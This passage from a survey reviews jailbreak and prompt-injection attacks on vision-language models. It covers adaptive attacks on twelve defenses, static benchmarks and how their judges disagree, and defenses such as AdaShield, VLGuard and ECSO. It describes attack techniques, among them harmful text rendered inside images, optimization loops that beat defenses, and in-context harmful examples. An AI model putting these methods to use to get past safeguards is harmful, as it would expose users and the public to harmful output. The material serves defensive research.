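Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image affects a VLM's language model more like a change to its internal state than like ordinary input, because the model learned mainly from text. This is partly an analogy, since pixels are an input to the VLM as a whole, but their experiments support it. Image jailbreaks transferred between VLMs that represented images in very similar ways, and text jailbreaks made for two VLMs worked on some others up to 100% of the time.

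Attacks do not always transfer poorly between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that transfers much better than earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026) also fooled commercial models with images made on other networks, although those attacks mostly made the models misidentify what a picture showed and did not have to overcome a refusal.

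Poor transfer gives some protection to a company that keeps its weights secret. It also makes transferred images a bad test of a defense. If an image made for one VLM fails on another with a new defense, it might have failed without the defense too. Developers have their own models' weights, so they can run the stronger white-box test even if most outsiders can't.

### Twelve text defenses under adaptive attack

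*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of adaptive attacks on language-model defenses, used text. It tested twelve defenses, two meant to stop jailbreaks and ten meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

Three of the defenses add protective wording to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate model to detect attacks, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Many designers had tested their defenses against fixed sets of attacks or had run general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than what image researchers did a decade earlier.

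Their own attacks all follow one loop: propose some inputs, score the results, keep the most promising and use them to propose better ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient search, which they found unreliable for text and used on only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts.
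- Human testers, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense with the methods they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against ten of the twelve defenses, though most of the designers had reported rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 96%, up from 2% under a static attack. The rate was lower, at 71%, against a detector called PIGuard. The researchers scored the
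remaining defense, Data Sentinel, differently. It uses a hidden check, but they made the protected model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

Seven of the defenses can be added to any model, so Nasr and colleagues could compare models with and without them. The table gives the ASR on two models from 2025, first for a static attack and then for the evolutionary search.

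| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

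The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A designer who tested with that model and attack would have measured a perfect score for any defense, including one that did nothing. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack never beat PIGuard or MELON, but the search beat both most of the time.

Compared with the baselines, PIGuard lowered the search's success rate by more than 25 points on both models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting, which marks some of the text with special symbols, helped GPT-5 Mini but did almost nothing for Gemini. The row for Protect AI leaves out some of the tasks, so its 81% doesn't show that this detector made GPT-5 Mini less safe.

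The search worked better with information about the defense. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, its success rate rose from 76% with no information to 95% with a full description. Many attacks needed few queries. Successful searches typically took 13 against undefended Gemini and 110 against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, the slowest combination in the table.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the people because many of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and two others did worse than the search. A defense that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against a large group of motivated people.

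The scoring needed human checks too. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score with a trick that revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

The study doesn't show that every possible defense fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that commit to a plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because their attack could not succeed against them in most of the chosen tasks. Such systems suit only some kinds of work. The results for GPT-5 Mini also somewhat support the view that newer models are harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to raise the attack's success rates against it, but they did not run one.

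This evidence is only indirect for image jailbreaks. None of the attacks used an image, and only two of the twelve defenses were built to stop jailbreaks, so the success rates can't serve as estimates for multimodal defenses. The gap between static and adaptive results is more likely to carry over, because the same gap appeared with image classifiers, where the models, attacks and defenses were all different. Gradient search also works well on pixels, which gives an attacker who has a VLM's weights an advantage that these text attackers mostly lacked.

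## Do the benchmarks measure robustness?

Benchmarks for multimodal jailbreaks mostly measure how often a model refuses a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that most of the text defenses they attacked were much less robust than static tests of this kind had suggested. Judges in the image benchmarks also disagree about what counts as a harmful reply, and few of these benchmarks check whether a defended model still answers harmless requests.

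### Four common test sets

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions for *MM-SafetyBench* in 13 scenarios, such as fraud, hate speech and financial advice. They paired each question with a generated picture of its subject, an image of its key words as text, and an image combining the two, for a total of 5,040 image-text pairs. In these pairs, the written question refers to the image instead of naming the subject. GPT-4 also judges the replies, and three engineers who checked its verdicts found them about as good as their own.

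The definition of an unsafe reply varies by scenario. In eight scenarios, a reply is unsafe only if it contains harmful content. In two political ones, any opinion is unsafe, and in the three on legal, financial and health questions, a reply is unsafe unless it says the model isn't qualified and warns of the risks. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, the combined images raised the average ASR from 41% to 72%. In the eight scenarios about harmful content, it rose from about 11% to 56%. In the other five, it was already 88% with no image. A defense that only taught the model to add disclaimers and avoid politics could therefore cut the average from 72% to 34% without blocking any requests for harmful content.

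*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack and SafeBench, a set of 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics. The attack shows the request as text in an image and keeps the written message neutral. Gong and colleagues considered automated judges too unstable, so they reviewed 66,000 replies by hand. They counted the attack as successful on a question if any of five attempts worked. On six open VLMs, it succeeded on an average of 82.5% of questions, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were asked as plain text.

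*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) presents VLGuard, a dataset with 2,000 images for training models to refuse and 1,000 for testing them. The test set has 558 harmless images, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request, and 442 harmful images, each paired with a single request. A keyword rule counts any reply to a harmful pair as a successful attack unless it contains a listed refusal phrase. For the harmless pairs, a version of GPT-4 that can read images compares the model's reply with one that GPT-4 wrote earlier.

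The largest set is JailBreakV-28K, from *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It has 8,000 image attacks, made with the methods of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and 20,000 text jailbreaks. The text jailbreaks are 5,000 prompts, each paired with four kinds of picture: a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated image. Luo and colleagues chose the prompts by running 89,940 candidates on eight language models and keeping those that worked on the most models. Llama Guard, a language model that labels content as harmful or harmless, judged the candidates and also scores the final results.

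The total score on JailBreakV-28K depends very little on images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text jailbreaks succeeded 59.9% of the time with a blank picture and 60.3% with a photograph. The overall attack success rate was 46.8%. A defense that stopped every image attack would lower that only to about 44%, whereas a perfect text filter that ignored the images would lower it to 3%.

All four are static attack sets. Every FigStep image has the same layout by default and comes with the same written message, so a defense can easily recognize the pattern. JailBreakV-28K contains prompts that worked well against eight particular language models, and nobody adjusts them when they fail on a new one. VLGuard's test barely involves an attack, because its harmful requests aren't designed to get around a refusal. Its test images also come from the same collections as its training images.

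### Easy to attack and easy to defend

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found it suspicious that attackers and defenders both do extremely well on these benchmarks. (VLLM is another abbreviation for a vision-language model.) In the published results they collected, fine-tuning on VLGuard cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 90.4% to zero. On another model, CogVLM, AdaShield, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, cut FigStep's success rate from 85.2% to zero and the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 83.6% to 1.4%.

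Guo, Jiao and colleagues found that the defenses carried over well to unseen jailbreak datasets, which suggests that each defense was not merely tuned to one benchmark. But the defended models also refused many harmless requests.

Guo, Jiao and colleagues showed this with two tests. In one, they asked models for a simple description of each harmless image in VLGuard. In the other, they gave models the written questions from MM-SafetyBench, which no longer contain the dangerous key words, either alone or with a blank image. Models trained on VLGuard and models given an AdaShield prompt often refused in both tests. The captioning result is the stronger evidence, because some of the written questions made no sense without their original image. Refusing those questions could be reasonable, and the researchers relied mainly on how much the refusal rate rose after a defense was added.

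Zong and colleagues had reported almost no loss of helpfulness from the same training. Human raters compared replies to VLGuard's harmless pairs from before and after training, and had no consistent preference. Both findings can be true if over-refusal depends on the kind of harmless request. The harmless questions in VLGuard's test came from the same process as those in its training set, so a trained model had seen many like them. A plain request for a caption was less like its training examples, and many of the pictures came from collections of memes, misleading advertisements and privacy-sensitive photographs, which may look much like the images the model had learned to refuse.

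Guo, Jiao and colleagues also disagree with Zong and colleagues about why the attacks work. Zong and colleagues blame the training that adds vision to a language model, which they found makes it forget some of its safety training, while Guo, Jiao and colleagues blame the images themselves. In three VLMs, the internal representations of harmful and harmless text-only requests remained mostly separate even after the vision training, but they overlapped much more when an image came with the request. Both explanations could be partly right, since images could further weaken the safety of a model that has already forgotten some of its safety training.

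### Judges that disagree

Published success rates for FigStep on LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 8% to 90%. The table includes results from *MMJ-Bench*, a later framework by Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025). It takes its requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that comes with a trained classifier for judging replies.

| Study | Requests | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | FigStep's own | Refusal phrases | 90.4% |
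| Gong and colleagues | FigStep's own, five tries each | People | 84.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | GPT-4 | 84.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 50.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Their own | Llama Guard | 8.4% |

The requests and the number of attempts also differ between rows, so the choice of judge can't explain the whole range. In the two rows from Weng and colleagues, only the judge changed. Weng and colleagues suggest that VLMs often describe the harmful text in a picture without doing what it asks, and that GPT-4 counts the description as harmful while the classifier may not. The judge also changed which attack ranked first on average over six models. Under GPT-4 it was Hades, which relies largely on what the picture shows, and under the classifier it was ImgJP, which optimizes pixels.

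Guo, Jiao and colleagues measured how well the keyword rule agrees with Llama Guard, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Let $p_o$ be the share of replies on which two judges agree. Let $p_e$ be the share on which they would agree by luck, if each judge handed out the same number of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two judges each call 50 of 100 replies harmful and agree on 80. They would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$.

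For most combinations of model and dataset, kappa was negative or close to zero, so one judge's verdict gave almost no information about the other's. Whether a defense looked strong or weak could depend on which judge scored it.

Two judges can agree on most replies and still have a kappa of zero. If each judge calls 90 of 100 replies harmful, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so judges who agree on exactly 82 get a kappa of zero. Such lopsided totals are common in jailbreak tests, because undefended models fail most of the items and defended models pass nearly all of them. The low values therefore show that the judges seldom picked out the same exceptions, though they may have agreed on most replies. When a defense has an ASR near zero, those exceptions are the replies a tester most needs to find.

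The judges disagree partly because the keyword rule checks for a refusal and Llama Guard checks for harmful content. If a model misunderstands a request and describes the weather, the keyword rule counts a successful attack because the model did not refuse, but Llama Guard does not because the reply is harmless. The keyword rule also misses refusals in unusual words. When Guo, Jiao and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2.5 a written description of each image, its measured ASR on VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless images rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. They read the replies and found that the model had often declined without using any of the listed phrases.

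Definitions of harm also differ. Some MM-SafetyBench questions fall outside Llama Guard's categories of harm. Two of VLGuard's "harmful" requests that a language model had judged safe posed little actual risk.

The keyword rule is also easy to manipulate. Guo, Jiao and colleagues instructed three VLMs to answer every request and then add "I'm sorry". FigStep's measured ASR fell almost to zero on all three, although the instruction did nothing to stop a harmful answer. They repeated this on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding with only harmless questions, and the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%. The rule marked every response from one of the models, InternVL2, as a refusal, but the model's accuracy fell only slightly, so the rule was counting correct answers as refusals.

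This baseline shows that a near-zero ASR under a keyword rule is worthless without a second check, but not that the published defenses work only by adding apologies. Zong and colleagues also had people compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. The raters preferred the VLGuard-trained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B about 93% of the time on 30 harmful requests about harmless images, and about 97% of the time on 30 harmful images. The training therefore improved replies to those requests, even if it made replies to harmless ones worse.

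### Refusing without looking

A benchmark for image jailbreaks should require the model to look at the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found that several don't, because the written request already gives away the danger in the picture. They call this visual safety information leakage. If $J$ is a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, an unsafe pair of text $T$ and image $I$ leaks when

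$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

A version of Llama Guard that can read images classified image-text pairs from four datasets. In VLSafe, it labeled 91.35% of the pairs unsafe, and it labeled 91.08% unsafe both as pairs and from the text alone. The two rates differed by less than one percentage point in all four datasets, which included SafeBench and the plain requests in JailBreakV-28K.

The judge may have made leakage look more common than it is. It labeled only 54.8% of the SafeBench pairs unsafe, although the designers wrote every question to be harmful. If it relied mostly on text, it would have missed pairs in which only the picture reveals the danger, and those are the pairs that don't leak.

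Two other experiments support the finding, though. Guo, Jiao and colleagues gave the written requests from VLSafe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that can't see images, and it let through only 0.7%. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse, using only text. Its share of safe replies on SafeBench rose from 50.6% to 96.4%, close to the 99.2% it reached after training on images and text. On VLSafe, text-only training did slightly better than training on both.

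Zong and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for FigStep. Safety training on text alone lowered its success rate only from 90.4% to 87%, while training on VLGuard's images lowered it to zero. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. FigStep's written message is neutral, but Hu and colleagues show a SafeBench pair whose text repeats what the image displays, so they apparently did not use the attack in its original form. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zong and colleagues' text-only training also did little against VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless images, where the danger is in the text. The two studies also used different training data, which may matter as much.

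Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to remove the leak. It has 2,241 image-text pairs in six categories: violence, illegal activity, self-harm, erotic content, hate and privacy. They began with harmful requests about real or planned images and had GPT-4o rewrite each request so that it sounded harmless alone. They discarded rewrites that still revealed the danger or had lost their meaning, then generated the missing images. A model and human reviewers removed pairs whose image and text did not match or were not dangerous together. In one pair, the picture shows drugs and syringes, and the text asks only about getting fast results with the equipment.

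Open and commercial models, including GPT-4o, did poorly on VLSBench. Models with 78 billion parameters struggled, as did those with 2 billion. Training on text alone now did worse than training on images and text, and none of the training methods made the models satisfactorily safe. This makes VLSBench a better test of whether a model detects danger in a picture. But it is a static set, and a model that refused everything would pass because the filtering removed the safe pairs.

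### Two larger frameworks

Newer frameworks run many attacks against many defenses under the same conditions. Weng and colleagues tested six attacks, three content-based and three that optimize pixels, against four defenses on six open VLMs. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. VLGuard training was the most consistent defense and reduced the success rate of every attack to zero on two versions of LLaVA. On Qwen-VL, however, it reduced FigStep's success rate only from 42% to 33%.

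Some models looked safe only because they failed to follow the attack. InstructBLIP repeated the text in FigStep's images, and MiniGPT-4 replied that it could not generate pictures. Liu and colleagues had seen the same problem and added a refusal rate to MM-SafetyBench to distinguish models that decline from models that are confused. None of the models they tested had both a low ASR and a high refusal rate.

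No attack in MMJ-Bench adapts to a defense, because Weng and colleagues generated the attack inputs before running them through each defense. They made most of the pixel-optimized images on substitute models, and such images rarely transfer to other models. On Qwen-VL, these attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even with no defense, when GPT-4 judged the responses. The published results include no baseline for the same requests without an attack, so the images may have contributed nothing to those successes.

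Two of the defenses were tested only against the type of attack they were built for. AdaShield was tested against content-based attacks, and CIDER, which looks for signs of pixel optimization, was tested against pixel-optimized ones. An attacker who knew CIDER was in use could switch to readable text.

Weng and colleagues used MM-Vet, on which GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1, to test how the defenses affect harmless use. JailGuard, which alters copies of an input and compares the model's replies to them, cut Qwen-VL's score from 0.49 to 0.25 and that of the smaller MiniGPT-4 from 0.23 to 0.04. CIDER also lowered most scores. AdaShield halved LLaVA-1.5's score, from 0.31 to 0.15, although Weng and colleagues conclude that AdaShield and VLGuard had little effect or a positive one. MM-Vet tests general skills such as reading text and arithmetic, so it would not detect a model that refuses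 harmless requests only when they look risky.

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) is a larger framework with 13 attacks and 15 defenses. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 each for how well it fulfills the request and how detailed it is. An attack succeeds only if all three scores are at least 3. Under this rule, a very harmful reply that gives little detail counts as a failed attack, so the success rates are not comparable with those from other benchmarks. The MML attack, which disguises the request across text and image, succeeded 50.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.3% on GPT-5 and 7.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

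Jia and colleagues tested 13 of the defenses on GPT-4o against four attacks. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for six of them, and the last column gives the highest figure in each row.

| Defense | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% | 56.6% |
| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% | 56.1% |
| CIDER | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% | 55.5% |
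| AdaShield | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 18.7% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 14.9% |

The last column shows what an attacker could do by picking the best of four ready-made attacks, which is a simple substitute for an adaptive attack. JailGuard was the best of the 13 defenses against CS-DJ, but it would barely hinder such an attacker. The figure in this column is at least 14.9% for every defense. An attacker who could modify the attacks should do at least as well.

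Jia and colleagues don't describe any attack that adapts to a defense. Their framework includes white-box attacks, which are the natural starting point for adaptive ones, but they ran these only on an undefended MiniGPT-4. The best white-box attack succeeded 62.9% of the time. All of their defense results come from black-box attacks.

The remaining two defenses, VLGuard and CoCa, ran on LLaVA-1.5, where two of the four attacks almost never worked even without a defense. CS-DJ had an ASR of zero, and MML had less than 1%. These two tests have the same flaw as Nasr and colleagues' static attack on GPT-5 Mini. MML's success rate rose by less than one percentage point after VLGuard training, which is too little to support Jia and colleagues' suggestion that the training may have opened a new weakness.

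OmniSafeBench-MM also lacks a set of harmless requests. Jia and colleagues present its three scores as a way to study the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but the scores cover only replies to harmful requests. QGuard's 0.1% against MML could mean that QGuard recognizes the attack or that it blocks every input in that unusual format, including harmless ones.

Benchmarks from 2026 score replies in more detail and cover more situations than earlier ones. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models and labels each item by type of risk, severity, and how well the text and the image each hide the danger. It scores whether a reply is reliable at all separately from whether it exposes anyone to risk, which should help distinguish safe models from confused ones. It also compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer. *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday multi-turn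 conversations. Guo, Jiao and colleagues had predicted a cycle in which researchers publish a benchmark, defenses saturate it, and researchers publish another. Finer scoring makes each benchmark more informative, but it doesn't make the attacks adapt to the defense being tested.

### What static sets are good for

Testing a defense on a static set takes far less work than testing it with adaptive attacks. Gong and colleagues offered FigStep as a convenient baseline and made a 50-question version for quick experiments. MM-SafetyBench also has a small version, with 504 pairs.

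They are also repeatable. A static set with a fixed judge makes defenses easier to compare, as AutoAttack did for image classifiers. A defense that fails against a published attack from 2023 needs no further testing, and many real users will only copy published attacks.

Static sets are repeatable, which makes them particularly useful for catching regressions, where a change to a model makes it less safe. Zong and colleagues sent the same written requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model inside it. On a standard set of harmful questions, Vicuna did not refuse 9.5% and LLaVA did not refuse 26.5%. MiniGPT-v2 complied with 19% of another set of harmful instructions, while the language model it was built on complied with none. Neither comparison involved an attacker, and a developer could run the same check before every release.

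## Do safety prompts, fine-tuning and guard models stop attacks they have not seen?

Safety prompts, fine-tuning and guard models stop many attacks that their designers didn't plan for. But in the few tests where the attacker targeted the defense itself, the attack removed more than half of the benefit. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests about photographs may also refuse one typed into an image, because the two are similar. An attacker who has studied the defense looks for the inputs it handles worst. Most published results come from attacks that differ from the designers' examples but weren't designed to beat the defense.

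### AdaShield

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a protective instruction to the user's request without changing the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models. The simplest version uses one fixed instruction to check the image for harmful text or objects, consider the image and the request together, reply "I am sorry" if they are harmful, and otherwise carry out the request.

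The full version builds a collection of instructions from example attacks:

1. Send the VLM an example attack along with the current instruction.
2. If the attack succeeds, give the failed instruction and the harmful reply to another language model, Vicuna, which writes a new instruction. Repeat until the VLM refuses.
3. Try the new instruction on a few other attacks and drop it if it does badly.
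4. Have GPT-4 reword the surviving instructions for variety, and store each one with the attack that led to it.

AdaShield uses CLIP to compare a request's text and image with each stored attack, then adds the instruction paired with the closest match. If the highest similarity score is below 0.7, it treats the request as harmless and adds nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. They used 50 FigStep requests to write the instructions, 20 to check them and the other 430 for the test (*Appendix For AdaShield*). The test therefore used new requests but the same attack. The table shows the ASR on FigStep as judged by a keyword rule and by a GPT model.

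| Model | Keywords, no defense | Keywords, AdaShield | GPT, no defense | GPT, AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 85.2% | 0% | 62.7% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.5% | 10.5% | 87.2% | 22.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 95.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |

The result for CogVLM holds under both the keyword rule and the GPT judge. On MiniGPT-v2, the keyword rule shows a drop of almost 96 points, but the GPT judge rated hardly any replies as harmful to begin with. On LLaVA, AdaShield let through twice as many attacks by the GPT judge's count as by the keyword count. The keyword list contains common words such as "avoid" and "regret", so the rule can easily count a harmful reply as a refusal.

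The keyword rule also favors this defense, because AdaShield's instructions tell the model to use one of the phrases on the list. When Wang and colleagues took "I am sorry" out of the fixed instruction and only asked the model not to engage, CogVLM's ASR on FigStep rose from zero to 80.8%. They concluded that a model needs to be told exactly how to refuse. But they scored this comparison with keywords alone, so some of the additional attacks counted as successes may have been refusals worded differently.

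The full version lowered LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, the general test of image understanding, only from 36.8 to 36.3 out of 100, but the later test by Weng and colleagues found a much larger loss. The fixed instruction cut MiniGPT-v2's MM-Vet score from 14.8 to 1.4.

### VLGuard

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Zong and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to write roughly 3,000 pairs of requests and example answers for VLGuard's 2,000 training images. The pairs follow the same pattern as VLGuard's test set, and the answer in every harmful pair is a refusal that explains the problem. Because the same harmless picture appears with both a harmless and a harmful request, the model can't do well by learning only which pictures to refuse.

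Developers can mix these examples into a VLM's original training data or use them to fine-tune a finished model. When mixed into LLaVA-1.5's training data, they made up 0.3% of it. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B in less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors. They added 5,000 ordinary examples to limit over-refusal. The resulting model answered 80.8% of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 41.6% without the ordinary examples and 91.2% before any safety training.

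VLGuard's training data did not include FigStep, yet FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to zero, whether measured by the keyword rule or by Llama Guard. This is better evidence of generalization than AdaShield's result, although FigStep's images were not entirely unfamiliar, because VLGuard's memes and advertisements also contain text. The refusals also carried over to new topics. A model trained on 500 images, none of them about privacy, refused every harmful privacy image in the test.

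### ECSO

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, observed that VLMs can often recognize a harmful reply even when an image has led them to write it. Their method, ECSO, uses this ability and needs no training:

1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. The same VLM judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user gets the answer.
3. Otherwise, the VLM describes the image in words, with the user's request in mind.
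4. The VLM answers again, using the description in place of the image.

ECSO's last step turns the input into plain text, which the language model's refusal training covers best. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gou and colleagues reported safety improvements of 37.6% on MM-SafetyBench's combined images and 71.3% on VLSafe. VLSafe suits ECSO unusually well because its written requests nearly always reveal the danger without the image. ECSO should help less when the danger lies in a visual detail that the description leaves out.

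### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a VLM's inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is itself a VLM, fine-tuned to label a user's text and image, or the model's reply to them, as safe or unsafe. The operator then blocks whatever the guard labels unsafe. Blocking a request at the input saves the compute needed to answer it, but screening the output can catch a harmful reply regardless of how the attacker obtained it.

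MLLM-Protector uses a detector to find harmful replies and another model to rewrite them. When Wang and colleagues tested it against FigStep, the attack success rate, as scored by a GPT judge, fell only from 87.2% to 76.5% on LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 62.7% to 54.4% on CogVLM. In MM-SafetyBench's sexual content category, the detector classified only 4.3% of LLaVA's replies correctly. But Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and in tests by Jia and colleagues, the same guard stopped almost every MML attack on GPT-4o. The models, attacks and judges all differed, so a guard's score on one combination is a poor guide to its score on another.

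Guo, Jiao and colleagues propose a text-only guard. A language model such as Llama 3.1 reads the written request, with or without an image caption, and decides whether the VLM should answer. They chose a language model because they considered the safety training of VLMs too unreliable, and found that this guard over-refused less than earlier defenses. Like ECSO, it can detect danger in the image only if the caption conveys it.

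### Benign examples in context

A defense from September 2026 targets a different kind of jailbreak, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat each example as evidence about how the model should behave. In their account, a model has a harmful mode $h$ and a safe mode $s$, and starts with a small probability $\lambda$ of being in the harmful one. Each harmful example $i$ adds an amount $\alpha_i$ to the log-odds of the harmful mode, and each benign example $j$ subtracts $\beta_j$:

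$$\log\frac{\Pr(h)}{\Pr(s)} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_i \alpha_i - \sum_j \beta_j$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 5%, which gives log-odds of about −2.9, and each example shifts the log-odds by 0.5. Eight harmful examples raise the log-odds to about 1.1, or a 74% chance of the harmful mode. Adding five benign examples lowers the chance to 19%.

A formula of this general shape, fitted to some of their attacks, predicted the success rates of others with an average error of about 3 percentage points. This supports the idea that the effects of examples add up, but it doesn't show that models have two modes. The attack also works on recent commercial models. On GPT-5.4, eight harmful examples with altered images raised the ASR from 15.8% to 44.5%, even though Zhang, Mistry and colleagues had computed the alterations on MiniGPT-4.

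The defense adds five benign examples just before the user's final question. Adding them to every request made models worse at ordinary tasks, so a small detector built on CLIP first gives each input a risk score from 0 to 1. Low-scoring inputs go straight to the model, high-scoring ones get a refusal, and those in between get the benign examples. On Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, about three-quarters of the attacks with altered images fell into the middle group. These attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time with no defense, 46.8% with refusals alone, 34.9% with benign examples alone and 25.6% with both.

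### Results on attacks that merely differ

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues also re-tested AdaShield and ECSO against FigStep and their own in-context attack, with GPT-5 as the judge. The in-context figures are for images altered within a budget of 16/255.

| Defense | FigStep, Qwen3-VL-2B | FigStep, Qwen3-VL-8B | FigStep, Kimi-VL | In-context, Qwen3-VL-2B | In-context, Qwen3-VL-8B | In-context, Kimi-VL |
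|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 67.6% | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| AdaShield | 15.0% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 47.6% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| ECSO | 18.5% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 41.3% | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| Benign examples for every input | 20.5% | 11.4% | 13.2% | 50.2% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Benign examples with detector | 10.5% | 7.5% | 5.8% | 33.9% | 25.6% | 24.5% |

Every defense helped against both FigStep and the in-context attack, even when its designers had not considered the attack. AdaShield's designers built it for content-based jailbreaks and left pixel-optimized ones to future work, yet it cut the in-context attack's success rate by 17 to 21 points. AdaShield beat ECSO on FigStep but lost to it on the in-context attack, so which defense is better depends on the attack.

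FigStep has also become a weak test. It succeeded about 90% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 15% of the time on an undefended Qwen3-VL-8B. On the larger Qwen3-VL-30B, it succeeded 6.5% of the time against the new defense and 6.8% against AdaShield. Across FigStep's 500 questions, that difference would amount to one or two questions.

Some of the earlier results show that these defenses can protect well against people who copy a published attack. In tests by Weng and colleagues, AdaShield cut the average success rate of MM-SafetyBench's attack on six VLMs from 22.2% to 2.0%. Even the fixed instruction, which anyone can paste into a prompt, cut it to 3.5%. An operator who sees a new attack spreading could add it to AdaShield's collection without retraining anything.

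More persistent attackers do better. Zong and colleagues ran TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting a text jailbreak in response to the target's replies. TAP adapts by trial and error, though nobody designed it specifically to defeat VLGuard. It succeeded 62% of the time on the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% after VLGuard fine-tuning and 20% when VLGuard was part of the original training. The average number of queries rose from 16 to about 21. The extra queries are a real obstacle for a casual user but a minor one for someone with an automated tool. Zong and colleagues also shortened the attack to save computation.

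Unfamiliar topics can weaken a defense, as unfamiliar attack methods can. Wang and colleagues built one AdaShield prompt collection from plainly harmful subjects, such as fraud and malware, and tested it on others, such as legal advice and political lobbying. The attack success rate on LLaVA was 27.4%, compared with 16.8% when the collection covered all the subjects. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* reports that existing safety training also falls short on challenging cases, and attributes this to weak reasoning about what an image shows.

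### Results on attacks aimed at the defense

Two of these studies include something close to an adaptive attack. Zong and colleagues ran the image attack of Qi and colleagues, with a budget of 16/255, on models already trained with VLGuard. This defense exists only in the weights, so an attack that computes gradients from those weights targets the whole defense. The table gives the share of replies that a toxicity classifier flagged.

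| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary image | Adversarial image |
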